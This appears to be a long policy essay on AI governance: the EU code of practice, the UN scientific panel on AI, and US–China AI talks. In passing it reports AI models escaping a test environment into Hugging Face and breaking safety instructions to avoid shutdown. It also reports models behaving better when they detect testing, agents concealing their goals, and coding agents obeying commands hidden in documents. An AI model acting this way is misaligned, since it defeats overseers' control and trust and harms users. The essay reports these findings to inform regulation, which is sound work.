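For Bremmer and Suleyman, inclusion means inviting everyone who is needed to make regulation work. They put technology companies first because they think governments neither understand nor control AI. They would also include scientists, ethicists, trade unions and civil society groups. Companies belong because they control the technology, scientists because of their knowledge, and trade unions because they speak for people whose jobs are at stake. Deciding what legal status companies should have is a separate and harder problem.

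A rule could require the drafters to publish a list of participants and their financial interests, accept comments on each draft and explain in writing why they rejected the main objections. Evidence that groups without a commercial interest had ever changed the text would be a better test than the number of participants.

The EU's code does fairly well here. Independent experts led the drafting over nine months and took comments from AI providers, civil society and other specialists. Its main limitation is that people outside Europe will be affected by the same models but had no government to represent them in the EU process.

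### Impermeable: how much the worst actor matters

Bremmer and Suleyman explain this principle by contrasting AI with climate change. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a large cut in one country can make up for inaction in another. They argue that AI safety instead depends on the "lowest common denominator", because a single dangerous model from the worst-governed country or company could harm everyone. They conclude that the rules must cover the whole world and the entire supply chain, from chip production to the final user, and that the regime should be easy to join and hard to leave.

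To test the claim, suppose 20 developers follow good safety rules and each independently has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that all 20 avoid disaster is 0.995^20, or about 90.5 percent, which leaves a 9.5 percent chance of at least one disaster. Then a careless outsider appears, with a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster.

| Case | Yearly chance of at least one disaster |
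|---|---|
| 20 careful developers | 9.5% |
| The same 20 and the outsider | 18.6% |
| The 20 halve their risk; the outsider stays at 10% | 14.4% |
| The outsider comes down to 0.5%; the 20 do not change | 10.0% |

One careless developer nearly doubles the total risk, and bringing it up to the common standard lowers that risk about twice as much as halving the risk from each of the others. So Bremmer and Suleyman are right that the worst actor matters most in this case. But safety also depends on the other 20 developers, whose improvements lower the total risk by more than four percentage points.

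The result also depends on how many developers there are. With 100 careful developers and the same outsider, the yearly risk is 45.5 percent. Reforming the outsider reduces it only to 39.7 percent, while halving each careful developer's risk reduces it to 29.9 percent. If AI development spreads to many smaller companies, which Bremmer and Suleyman considered possible, ordinary safety standards for everyone become more important than pursuing a single outsider.

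Some evidence suggests that raising the standards of careless developers would help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by AI researchers, notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, safety suffers partly because developers don't use methods that others already know, a problem that better research alone won't fix.

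An impermeable rule would apply to any developer whose models exceeded a certain level of capability, wherever the developer was based and whether or not it sold anything. To check whether the rules were impermeable, an observer would list the world's important developers and chip suppliers and count how many the rules actually bind.

The EU's rules fall well short of this. They cover only models put on the European market, including those from foreign companies. Leaving that market is costly for most of these companies, but a company that never sells in Europe has no European revenue to lose. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from an association of privacy professionals, points out that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Further down the supply chain, companies that modify someone else's model take on a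 provider's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The code exempts companies from its security commitment for any model that is less capable than some open-weight model. This makes sense, since a thief could download the better model instead. But it also means that releasing one powerful open-weight model removes the duty to secure all weaker models, including those made by other companies.

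### Targeted: matching tools to risks

In their December 2023 essay, Bremmer and Suleyman observed that climate policy has one overriding objective, to lower greenhouse gas emissions, while AI governance has many. They therefore wanted a "living and breathing taxonomy" of AI's possible effects and of the best way to govern each. They distinguished between problems that AI makes worse, such as privacy violations, and entirely new harms.

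Written as a rule, this principle would require a named body to keep a public register up to date. Each entry would give a risk, the point at which to intervene, the tool to use and the evidence that would show the tool was failing. A few invented entries illustrate this.

| Risk | Where to intervene | Tool | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with making a pathogen | Before a model's release | Mandatory tests and safeguards | Outside testers get past the safeguards |
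| Theft of a powerful model | The developer's computers | Mandatory security standards | Stolen copies circulate |
| Misuse of personal data | Data collection | Privacy law | Repeated violations by the same firms |
| Advanced chips in the wrong hands | The sale of chips | Licences and checks on buyers | Chips turn up with unlicensed users |
| Deceptive fake videos | Publication | Labels and voluntary guidance | Most fakes carry no label |

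The EU sorts AI in a broadly similar way. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk for AI systems, with nine banned practices at the top. General-purpose models have their own two tiers of duties. Companies that sign the code must examine a fixed set of risks, look for others, and update their assessments as they learn more. This is probably the principle that the EU meets best.

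Tailoring can go too far. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 safety measures. Depending on the risk, 70 to 91 percent agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective. Pre-release risk assessments and outside audits also ranked high. These are opinions rather than measured results, but they suggest that a few general tools would help against many dangers. A new regime could start with those and add specialized ones later.

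Regulators can't match tools to risks without knowing what the models do, so Bremmer and Suleyman want them to have direct access to important models, and staff who can use that access. The EU has granted the access. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The code gives outside evaluators free access to a company's most capable models on the market, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed. Except in unusual cases, the company can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

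Staffing is the weak point. Just before enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the experts behind the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, higher pay and faster hiring. They had also warned that nobody in the office was assigned to track new developments at the frontier.

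In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The incident happened before the new powers took effect, so it doesn't show that they fail. A fair test will be whether the AI Office hears about the next serious incident before the public does.

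### Where the principles conflict

A rule that has to apply everywhere is hard to change because every government has to adopt the change. Until they all do, developers can move to wherever the old version still applies. The main treaty on safety at sea partly solves this problem by having technical amendments take effect on a set date unless enough governments object. An AI treaty could likewise set the general duties and let experts update the tests and thresholds in an annex. But governments would have to agree in advance to rules they had not yet seen, which the United States and China would be especially reluctant to do.

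Strict rules can also drive away members that a watertight regime needs. Suppose the 20 careful developers from the earlier example, now without the outsider, face a stricter code. One quits in protest and becomes as careless as the outsider, while the code halves the yearly risk from each of the others to 0.25 percent. The overall yearly risk rises from 9.5 to 14.2 percent. The stricter code lowers the overall risk only if the yearly risk from the developer that quit stays below about 5 percent.

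This problem has already arisen in practice. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. The EU has backed a proposal for an international body to monitor AI safety, but only 22 countries had signed it by October 2026. Bremmer and Suleyman's formula of easy entry and difficult exit suggests a compromise in which members start with light duties, such as reporting incidents, and accept stricter ones once they depend on the benefits of membership. But the most careless developers would then face only light duties in the early years.

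The promise not to choke off innovation conflicts most directly with precaution. Proving that a model is safe costs money, which large companies can more easily afford. If the proof costs $5 million, that is half the revenue of a company with $10 million in revenue, but only 0.01% for one with $50 billion. A heavy burden of proof could therefore strengthen the few large firms whose power worried Bremmer and Suleyman.

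The EU's code allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies, which may also get exemptions from some reporting duties. This protects competition but leaves a gap in coverage, since a small company can be as careless as the outsider in the calculation. It would be safer to base exemptions on what a company's models can do than on how many people it employs.

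## Setting up the scientific panel

Somebody has to establish what a company's models can do before a regulator can base rules on it. Bremmer and Suleyman proposed giving this job to a scientific panel modelled on the IPCC. Governments trust the IPCC largely because of how it writes its reports, so the founders of an AI panel have to decide how much of that procedure to copy.

### How the IPCC writes a report

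The IPCC assesses published studies rather than doing its own research. Most of its authors are unpaid, and governments take part at every stage.

Experts draft an outline that sets the scope of each IPCC report, and the 195 member governments amend and agree on it. Governments and observer organizations then nominate authors. The IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists whom the governments elect, chooses among the nominees and tries to balance regions and disciplines.

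The authors send a first draft to outside experts and a second to experts and governments. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with every comment. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 sources and answered about 78,000 comments. Errors still get through. One of the 2007 reports gave 2035 as a likely date for the Himalayan glaciers to disappear, a claim with no scientific basis.

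Finally, government delegates meet the lead authors to approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The delegates decide by consensus, so one delegation can hold up a sentence for hours. The lead authors can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, which governments accept as a whole without editing. The latest complete cycle of reports took almost seven and a half years, from October 2015 to March 2023.

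A government that has approved every line of a summary can't easily dispute it at the next climate conference. But approval takes time, and governments sometimes remove content. In 2014, they cut charts from the summary on reducing emissions because the charts grouped countries' past emissions by income, which some delegations feared would count against them in negotiations. The charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer politicians read. In 2024 and 2025, governments met several times without agreeing even on when the next cycle's reports should appear. A government can also abandon what it approved, as the Trump administration did in January 2026 when it announced that the United States would leave the IPCC.

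### Three versions of an IPCC for AI

The panel in Eurasia Group's 2023 brief would assess risks, forecast scenarios and consider technical policy solutions. The brief does not specify who would appoint the members or whether governments would approve the text. That October, Suleyman and Eric Schmidt argued in the *Financial Times* for a narrower body, the International Panel on AI Safety, which they proposed with five others. They wanted scientists rather than diplomats to run it. It would gather existing research, track which models existed and what they could do, and warn governments about what was coming.

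Governments took up part of the idea within weeks. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, they backed a report on the science of AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UK government called the interim version the first joint international effort of its kind. The International AI Safety Report (2025) draws on more than 100 independent experts and focuses on general-purpose AI. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the latest in February 2026. The report is the closest thing to what Suleyman and Schmidt asked for, although it is not part of a permanent international organization.

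The UN took longer and set up something broader. Its advisers on AI recommended a scientific panel in September 2024, and member states promised one the same month. On August 26, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

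Choosing the members caused more trouble. More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 seats, according to a United Nations (2026) announcement. When the Secretary-General's list came before the General Assembly in February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Its representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", in line with the Trump administration's wider opposition to global AI rules. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 countries did not vote. Newsday reported that China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

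China asked the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and computers to develop AI, as a "core issue". It appears more interested in this than in controlling dangerous models. *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a response from Fudan University in Shanghai, praised the panel for putting poorer countries at the centre and noted its recognition of Chinese open-weight models. So China supports the panel and the United States opposes it, although two Americans serve on it in a personal capacity.

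### The design choices

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The Bureau, from nominations | The chair | The Secretary-General proposes a list; the General Assembly appoints |
| Who settles the text | Governments approve the summary | The authors, after comments from governments' nominees | The 40 members |
| How often it reports | Every six or seven years, with special reports between | Roughly yearly, with short updates | Yearly, with briefs as needed |
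| Advice on policy | Assesses options | Assesses evidence and methods, without recommendations | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |

Governments are more likely to listen to a panel they helped to choose, but they may choose loyalists. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes a fragile balance between governments' need for assessments that take account of politics and scientists' need to be free of it. The UN compromised by holding an open call for candidates and then having the General Assembly vote on the whole list. Countries could not reject individual candidates, so Ukraine, which objected to the Russian member's ties to a state-owned bank, abstained.

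The resolution allows the panel at most two members of any nationality. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. The United States and China together have a tenth of the seats but about 90 percent of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters.

The UN panel's members approve its text themselves, without needing governments to sign off. This saves at least months, but it means no government has endorsed the text. A compromise would be to let governments comment on a draft and require the panel to publish its replies. Readers could then see which changes each government wanted, and no government would have a veto.

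**How often it reports.** The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become three to eight times longer each year. Over a seven-year cycle like the IPCC's, they would become at least 4,000 times longer, so that cycle is too slow for AI. Even a yearly report would soon be out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that working groups report every six months, publish preliminary drafts as soon as they approved them, and add special reports in response to events. The resolution requires only one report a year but lets the panel issue as many thematic briefs as it likes.

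The UN gave policy to the Global Dialogue and science to the panel. According to the UN transcript, Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, explained why when the panel presented its first report. A journalist had told the co-chairs that the IPCC spent decades describing climate change without getting governments to act. Bengio replied that facts get distorted when people mix them with preferences, and mentioned the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries.

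The panel has trouble avoiding recommendations in practice. Its report states that "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which is a recommendation by any ordinary reading. Conditional advice would be more useful and easier to defend. If a government wanted to reduce a given risk, the panel could tell it which measures have worked, how well, and at what cost. The government would still choose the goal.

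Company staff could bring the panel the most knowledge of frontier models, but their employers also have the most to gain from a mild report. The IPCC has had authors from ExxonMobil. The UN resolution excludes UN employees from its panel but does not exclude AI company employees, provided they disclose their interests and no more than two members share an affiliation. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, lists the private sector among the members' backgrounds. One of the Chinese members, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a research laboratory. A stricter panel could take evidence from company scientists and ask them to check drafts for errors, but leave the writing to others.

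**Access to unpublished evidence.** The IPCC rarely has to deal with confidential evidence, because most climate data is public and its reviewers can ask to see the sources behind a draft. An AI panel with the same rule could not use a laboratory's confidential test results. It could instead let a few members read the results in private and publish only their conclusions, but outsiders would have to take those conclusions on trust. It could also rely on people who already have access, such as regulators with legal powers or the independent evaluators whom some companies have admitted. The resolution provides for neither arrangement. Under it, the panel's task is to synthesize "existing research", and the panel has no right to demand anything from a company.

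### What the preliminary report found

The UN Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026, although Chesterman gives the date as July. After a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, it released its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on July 1. Ressa said the members had written it in about a month and a half. They left wider consultation with outside experts until afterwards, and the report contains mistakes that an outside reviewer would probably have caught. For example, the executive summary states that over 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the body of the report, the figure is roughly 60 percent, the starting year is 1940, and it applies only to the United States.

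The panel's main finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. On Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI, the best score rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. On a test of doctoral-level science, it rose from 36 percent in 2023 to about 95 percent. Such tests are also becoming less informative, because models may have memorized published answers and many score too close to perfect to show which is better. Some models can detect when they are being tested, so they may behave better in safety tests than in ordinary use.

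That matters more as companies turn from chatbots to agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The panel found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and it found growing evidence that they sometimes don't. In laboratory experiments, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Outsiders can also hijack agents. In one study, attackers hid commands in documents or code, and widely used coding agents ran the commands in up to 84 percent of attempts.

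The panel's figures on company control of AI support the 2023 article. Private companies produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025. American institutions produced 59 such models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

The panel is more positive about the benefits of narrow tools than of general ones, and it stresses that results depend on where and how a tool is used. In India, an AI system has screened more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. It prevented blindness because a care network could already treat the people it identified. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved performance on math practice problems by 48 percent, and a tutoring version that gave hints improved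 it by 127 percent. When researchers later tested the students without help, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had never had AI. The hints largely prevented that loss.

Some of the most useful passages cover questions the panel could not settle. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 15 percent, relative to others, in the occupations most exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect. AI is lowering the expertise needed to make a biological weapon, but the panel could not say how large the danger is. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found little evidence about which work. That last gap may be the most serious for anyone designing a technoprudential regime, because writing a targeted rule requires knowing which tool suits which risk.

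The resolution also confines the panel to non-military matters, although Bremmer and Suleyman listed new weapons and accidental escalation among the dangers of AI. The United States and China would therefore need separate experts for an agreement on military AI.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. The sustainable-development institute IISD reported that Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as the priorities.

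The resolution limits each Dialogue to two days. This one produced a summary by its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, rather than an agreement among governments. Recurring themes included human rights, the protection of children, and the gap between rich and poor countries. These themes go beyond preventing AI crises and reflect who attended.

The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, should go further. Its co-chairs have to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. The panel's first comprehensive report is also due in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release. If the panel presents the report in New York, it will have had about ten months to write it, much longer than it had for its earlier report.

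### How a panel fails, and the evidence so far

A report can be out of date before anyone acts on it. The preliminary report's figures ran only to May 2026, and its score on Humanity's Last Exam was 45 percent. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave a score of 74.2 percent. Anthropic's model could use tools, which may account for some of the difference, but a minister who quoted the panel's July figure in December would still have been badly misinformed. Studies of jobs fall even further behind the technology, because they take a year or two to complete.

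The thematic briefs are the panel's best defence against this. The first, published on September 21, covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which OpenAI had confirmed about two months earlier. Two months is very quick for an international scientific body, though still too slow for a stability board. The panel can evidently change its plans, since the subject was not among the examples of future briefs it had given in July. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the brief, the panel concluded that basic security lapses were the immediate lesson, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

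Political editing is harder to detect. Governments have no formal opportunity to change the panel's text, which removes the most obvious way to do it. But 40 people who have to agree will also soften what they write. Ressa described the result as the minimum they all accepted, "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A reader who takes it for the panel's best estimate will underestimate the danger. The panel could address this by publishing the range of its members' views on the most contested questions, since its mandate includes recording scientific disagreements.

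Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the panel's definition of AI omits the people who develop and train it, which obscures who is accountable. Such an omission can be political even if nobody intended it. The criticism applies more to the definition than to the rest of the panel's report, which devotes a whole section to the few companies that control frontier models.

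Money and personal ties may do more damage. The UN provides staff from existing budgets, and the panel otherwise depends on donations. Its first donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest. The resolution requires members to disclose such conflicts, but it requires the UN to publish only the donations. Publishing the members' declarations as well would cost almost nothing. Britain made a similar request in February, urging the members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

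Lack of access is the failure with the clearest evidence, and most of that evidence comes from the panel itself. The UN Scientific Panel on AI found that the companies under evaluation largely design the evaluations, and that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Its account of how well Anthropic's Mythos model finds software flaws relies on publications by Anthropic and by Mozilla, which had used the model to repair its Firefox browser. The panel had no means of checking those publications, though they may well be accurate. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report does not provide much of a check either, because Bengio also chaired it and the panel took two of its own central points from it: the dependence on developers' goodwill and the dilemma of acting before the evidence is in.

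It is too early to tell whether governments will ignore the findings. Attendance in Geneva shows interest, but the country with three-quarters of the computing power opposes the panel's existence. The General Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel when it reviews its digital commitments in the session that starts in September 2027, well before the members' terms end in February 2029. That review could go badly for the panel if it has annoyed powerful governments, or if nobody uses its work and its budget is hard to justify. The consultations around the New York Dialogue will offer an early test, since anyone will be able to compare what governments agree on there with the panel's findings.

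## Opening a US–China channel

The UN panel can report that countries and companies are racing to build AI, but it can't slow them down. Bremmer and Suleyman gave that job to the US–China channel. They thought the two governments could start by slowing the spread of powerful systems, because both would suffer if criminals or lone attackers got one that could threaten a state.

*The AI power paradox* called for guardrails "proposed and policed by a third party", backed by arms-control monitoring of advanced chips and data centres. It also mentioned "interventionist cybertools", which presumably means hacking the computers that run a dangerous model to disable it.

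Eurasia Group wants to make the largest technology companies co-founders, which has a practical reason, since companies own most of the American data centres that inspectors would need to enter. But the founders would not be equally independent. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves wrote that China had woven its technology companies into the state, so the Chinese companies might just repeat Beijing's position.

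The Cold War offers only a partial precedent for third-party inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union mostly monitored each other, first with satellites and later, under a 1987 missile treaty, with their own inspectors. The IAEA mainly checked that countries without nuclear weapons were not secretly building them. There is therefore a better precedent for using an outside inspector to stop AI from spreading to other countries than to restrain the two leaders. An inspector would also be hard to find, since the United States voted against even a UN panel that only writes reports.

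### Steps in order of difficulty

The two governments could begin with much less than inspections. The table lists five possible steps, from easiest to hardest.

| Step | What each side must reveal | What each side must believe |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | Who is in charge of AI policy and what worries them | The other side has come to discuss risks and not just to be seen talking |
| Warnings of incidents | That something has gone wrong, and how to contain it | The warning is true and does not cover for an attack |
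| Exchange of testing methods | How it looks for dangerous abilities in a model | The other side won't use the tests to build what they detect |
| Declared limits | What it promises not to do | The other side has its own reasons to keep the promise |
| Verified limits | Where its chips are and roughly what they are doing | Inspectors will catch cheating in time and won't steal secrets |

If the United States and China only declare their limits, they reveal almost nothing, so each has to take the other's word. Verifying the limits requires less trust but far more openness, and an inspector who can confirm what a data centre is doing may also learn how to copy it.

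Warnings matter because an accident can look like an attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing raised this danger before the leaders' summit in May 2026, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company, much as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Officials in Beijing would see an intrusion into critical infrastructure from American servers. If officials in Washington called within hours, they could explain what the agent was and how to block it, which would make retaliation less likely. But they would have to admit fault and reveal what the model can do, so they would be tempted to wait. They might not know about the break-in unless a rule required the company to tell them quickly.

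Testing methods are also awkward to share, because a good test of whether a model can attack computer networks shows what a successful attack looks like. The two sides could start with safer subjects, such as how to tell whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Countries don't have to take these steps in order. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, and the same year they agreed with Britain to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. The agreement left out underground tests, which were much harder to check without inspectors. Washington and Moscow didn't agree to limit their missiles until 1972. Limits on AI may also come sooner where each side can check them from a distance.

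### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count. Few factories can make the most advanced ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC produces most of those that American firms design. A regulator could register each chip when it leaves the factory and require its owner to report every sale or move. Inspectors could then visit data centres and compare the chips there with the register.

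Inspectors could check a declared site by sampling its chips. If a site declares 100,000 chips and 5 percent of them are missing, an inspector who looks for 60 chosen at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing, since 1 − 0.95^60 is about 0.95. To detect a loss of 1 percent with the same confidence, the inspector would need to check about 300. Sampling therefore makes it easy to confirm what a country has declared. Finding an undeclared site is much harder, and inspectors would depend on satellite images, electricity use and informants.

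A very large training run would be difficult to hide. Suppose the two countries agree to report any run of more than 10^27 operations. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second might manage 40 percent of that in practice, so the run would take 2.5 × 10^12 chip-seconds, or about 29 million chip-days. To finish in 100 days, a company would need about 290,000 chips. If each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site needs about 400 megawatts, roughly the output of a medium-sized power station.

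However, counting chips does not show what they are being used for. A company can use the same building to train a new model or to answer questions from millions of customers. To tell which it was doing, inspectors would need records of the work, or monitoring equipment that both governments trusted. Companies would resist handing over records that could reveal their methods.

Even a perfect count would not cover models that companies had already trained, since a stolen copy could run in an ordinary data centre among thousands of legitimate customers. Efficiency gains would also weaken the limit. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year, then after three years the run in the example would need only an eighth as much, or about 36,000 chips and 50 megawatts, and nobody would have to report it. The threshold would have to fall over time, so the two governments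 would have to renegotiate it or give experts the power to change it.

Finally, a company can rent chips abroad. If a Chinese laboratory trains its model in a Malaysian data centre, an inspector in China will not find the training run. The data centre's owner may know who is paying, or may know only the name of a shell company. Chip monitoring would therefore need the cooperation of every country with large data centres, even if only two governments had agreed to limits.

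### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) describe this as a mismatch in their Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

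The two governments also wanted different things. China saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks had done, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The US focused more narrowly on managing AI risks to national security. China suspended the climate talks in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. If AI talks serve as a symbol of good relations, they may also stop when relations turn bad, which is when a warning would be most useful.

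In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its policy depend on the other's, and that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Each country gave up little by declaring this limit, because it presumably wanted to keep AI away from that decision anyway. The declaration included no means of verification.

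Official talks then stopped for about two years. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the talks' revival to April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic gave selected organizations access so that they could repair their systems. None of these organizations were Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a request from a Chinese think tank.

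Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said it would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. On May 19, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the dialogue but spoke only of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

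Later that month, Xi visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that there were no major breakthroughs. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other.

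The two governments' announcements differed. The White House said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, but the Chinese text kept the usual term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House promising another exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government promising one "in November 2026". These differences are trivial, but they suggest that the governments had not agreed on a single text, which a binding limit would require.

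On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

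Bessent made the most specific claim on November 20. He said in an interview that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention such an agreement.

Bessent also described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" at one point and only the launch of a "major military operation" at another. The first version would require a person to approve each target that an AI system selected, while the second would let a person approve a campaign and leave AI to choose every target in it. On November 28, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

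In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, BigGo Finance reported, he said he opposed strong regulation meant to control the technology and would not allow it. His administration's vote against the UN panel fits that position. So far he has accepted from Xi a means of reporting incidents and some general statements, none of which limits what American companies can build. A third party with the power to police the two countries could impose such limits. China has expressed much more support for international rules, but it has not publicly offered to limit its own models or let inspectors into its data centres either.

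### A technical exchange or arms control

MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks should stay modest. Specialists from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test models and how they reduce risks such as cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and failures in critical infrastructure. Following Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, they propose "parallel" steps, in which each country adopts safety measures for its own benefit rather than in exchange for concessions from the other.

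There are good reasons to start narrowly. A country benefits from securing its laboratories against theft whatever its rival does, so this step needs no treaty or inspectors. Some influential Chinese experts also favour a narrow start. Xiao Qian has called a sweeping framework unrealistic, and in September she again argued for practical cooperation alongside competition (Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials think the talks would also give Washington some insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Because this reasoning is public, Chinese officials may say less in the talks.

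In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing forum modelled partly on the two countries' regular military talks about safety at sea. They find that such forums last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. But these conditions do not guarantee that a forum will last. China cancelled the maritime talks too after Pelosi's visit, and they did not resume until 2024.

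The main weakness of parallel steps is that they do little about the race. A country will not delay its best model for six months if it thinks its rival will use the time to overtake it. It might agree if it could verify that its rival was delaying too, and arms control is meant to secure that kind of restraint. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to aim for agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo takes a position in between, favoring agreed red lines on issues such as cyberattacks and the theft of models.

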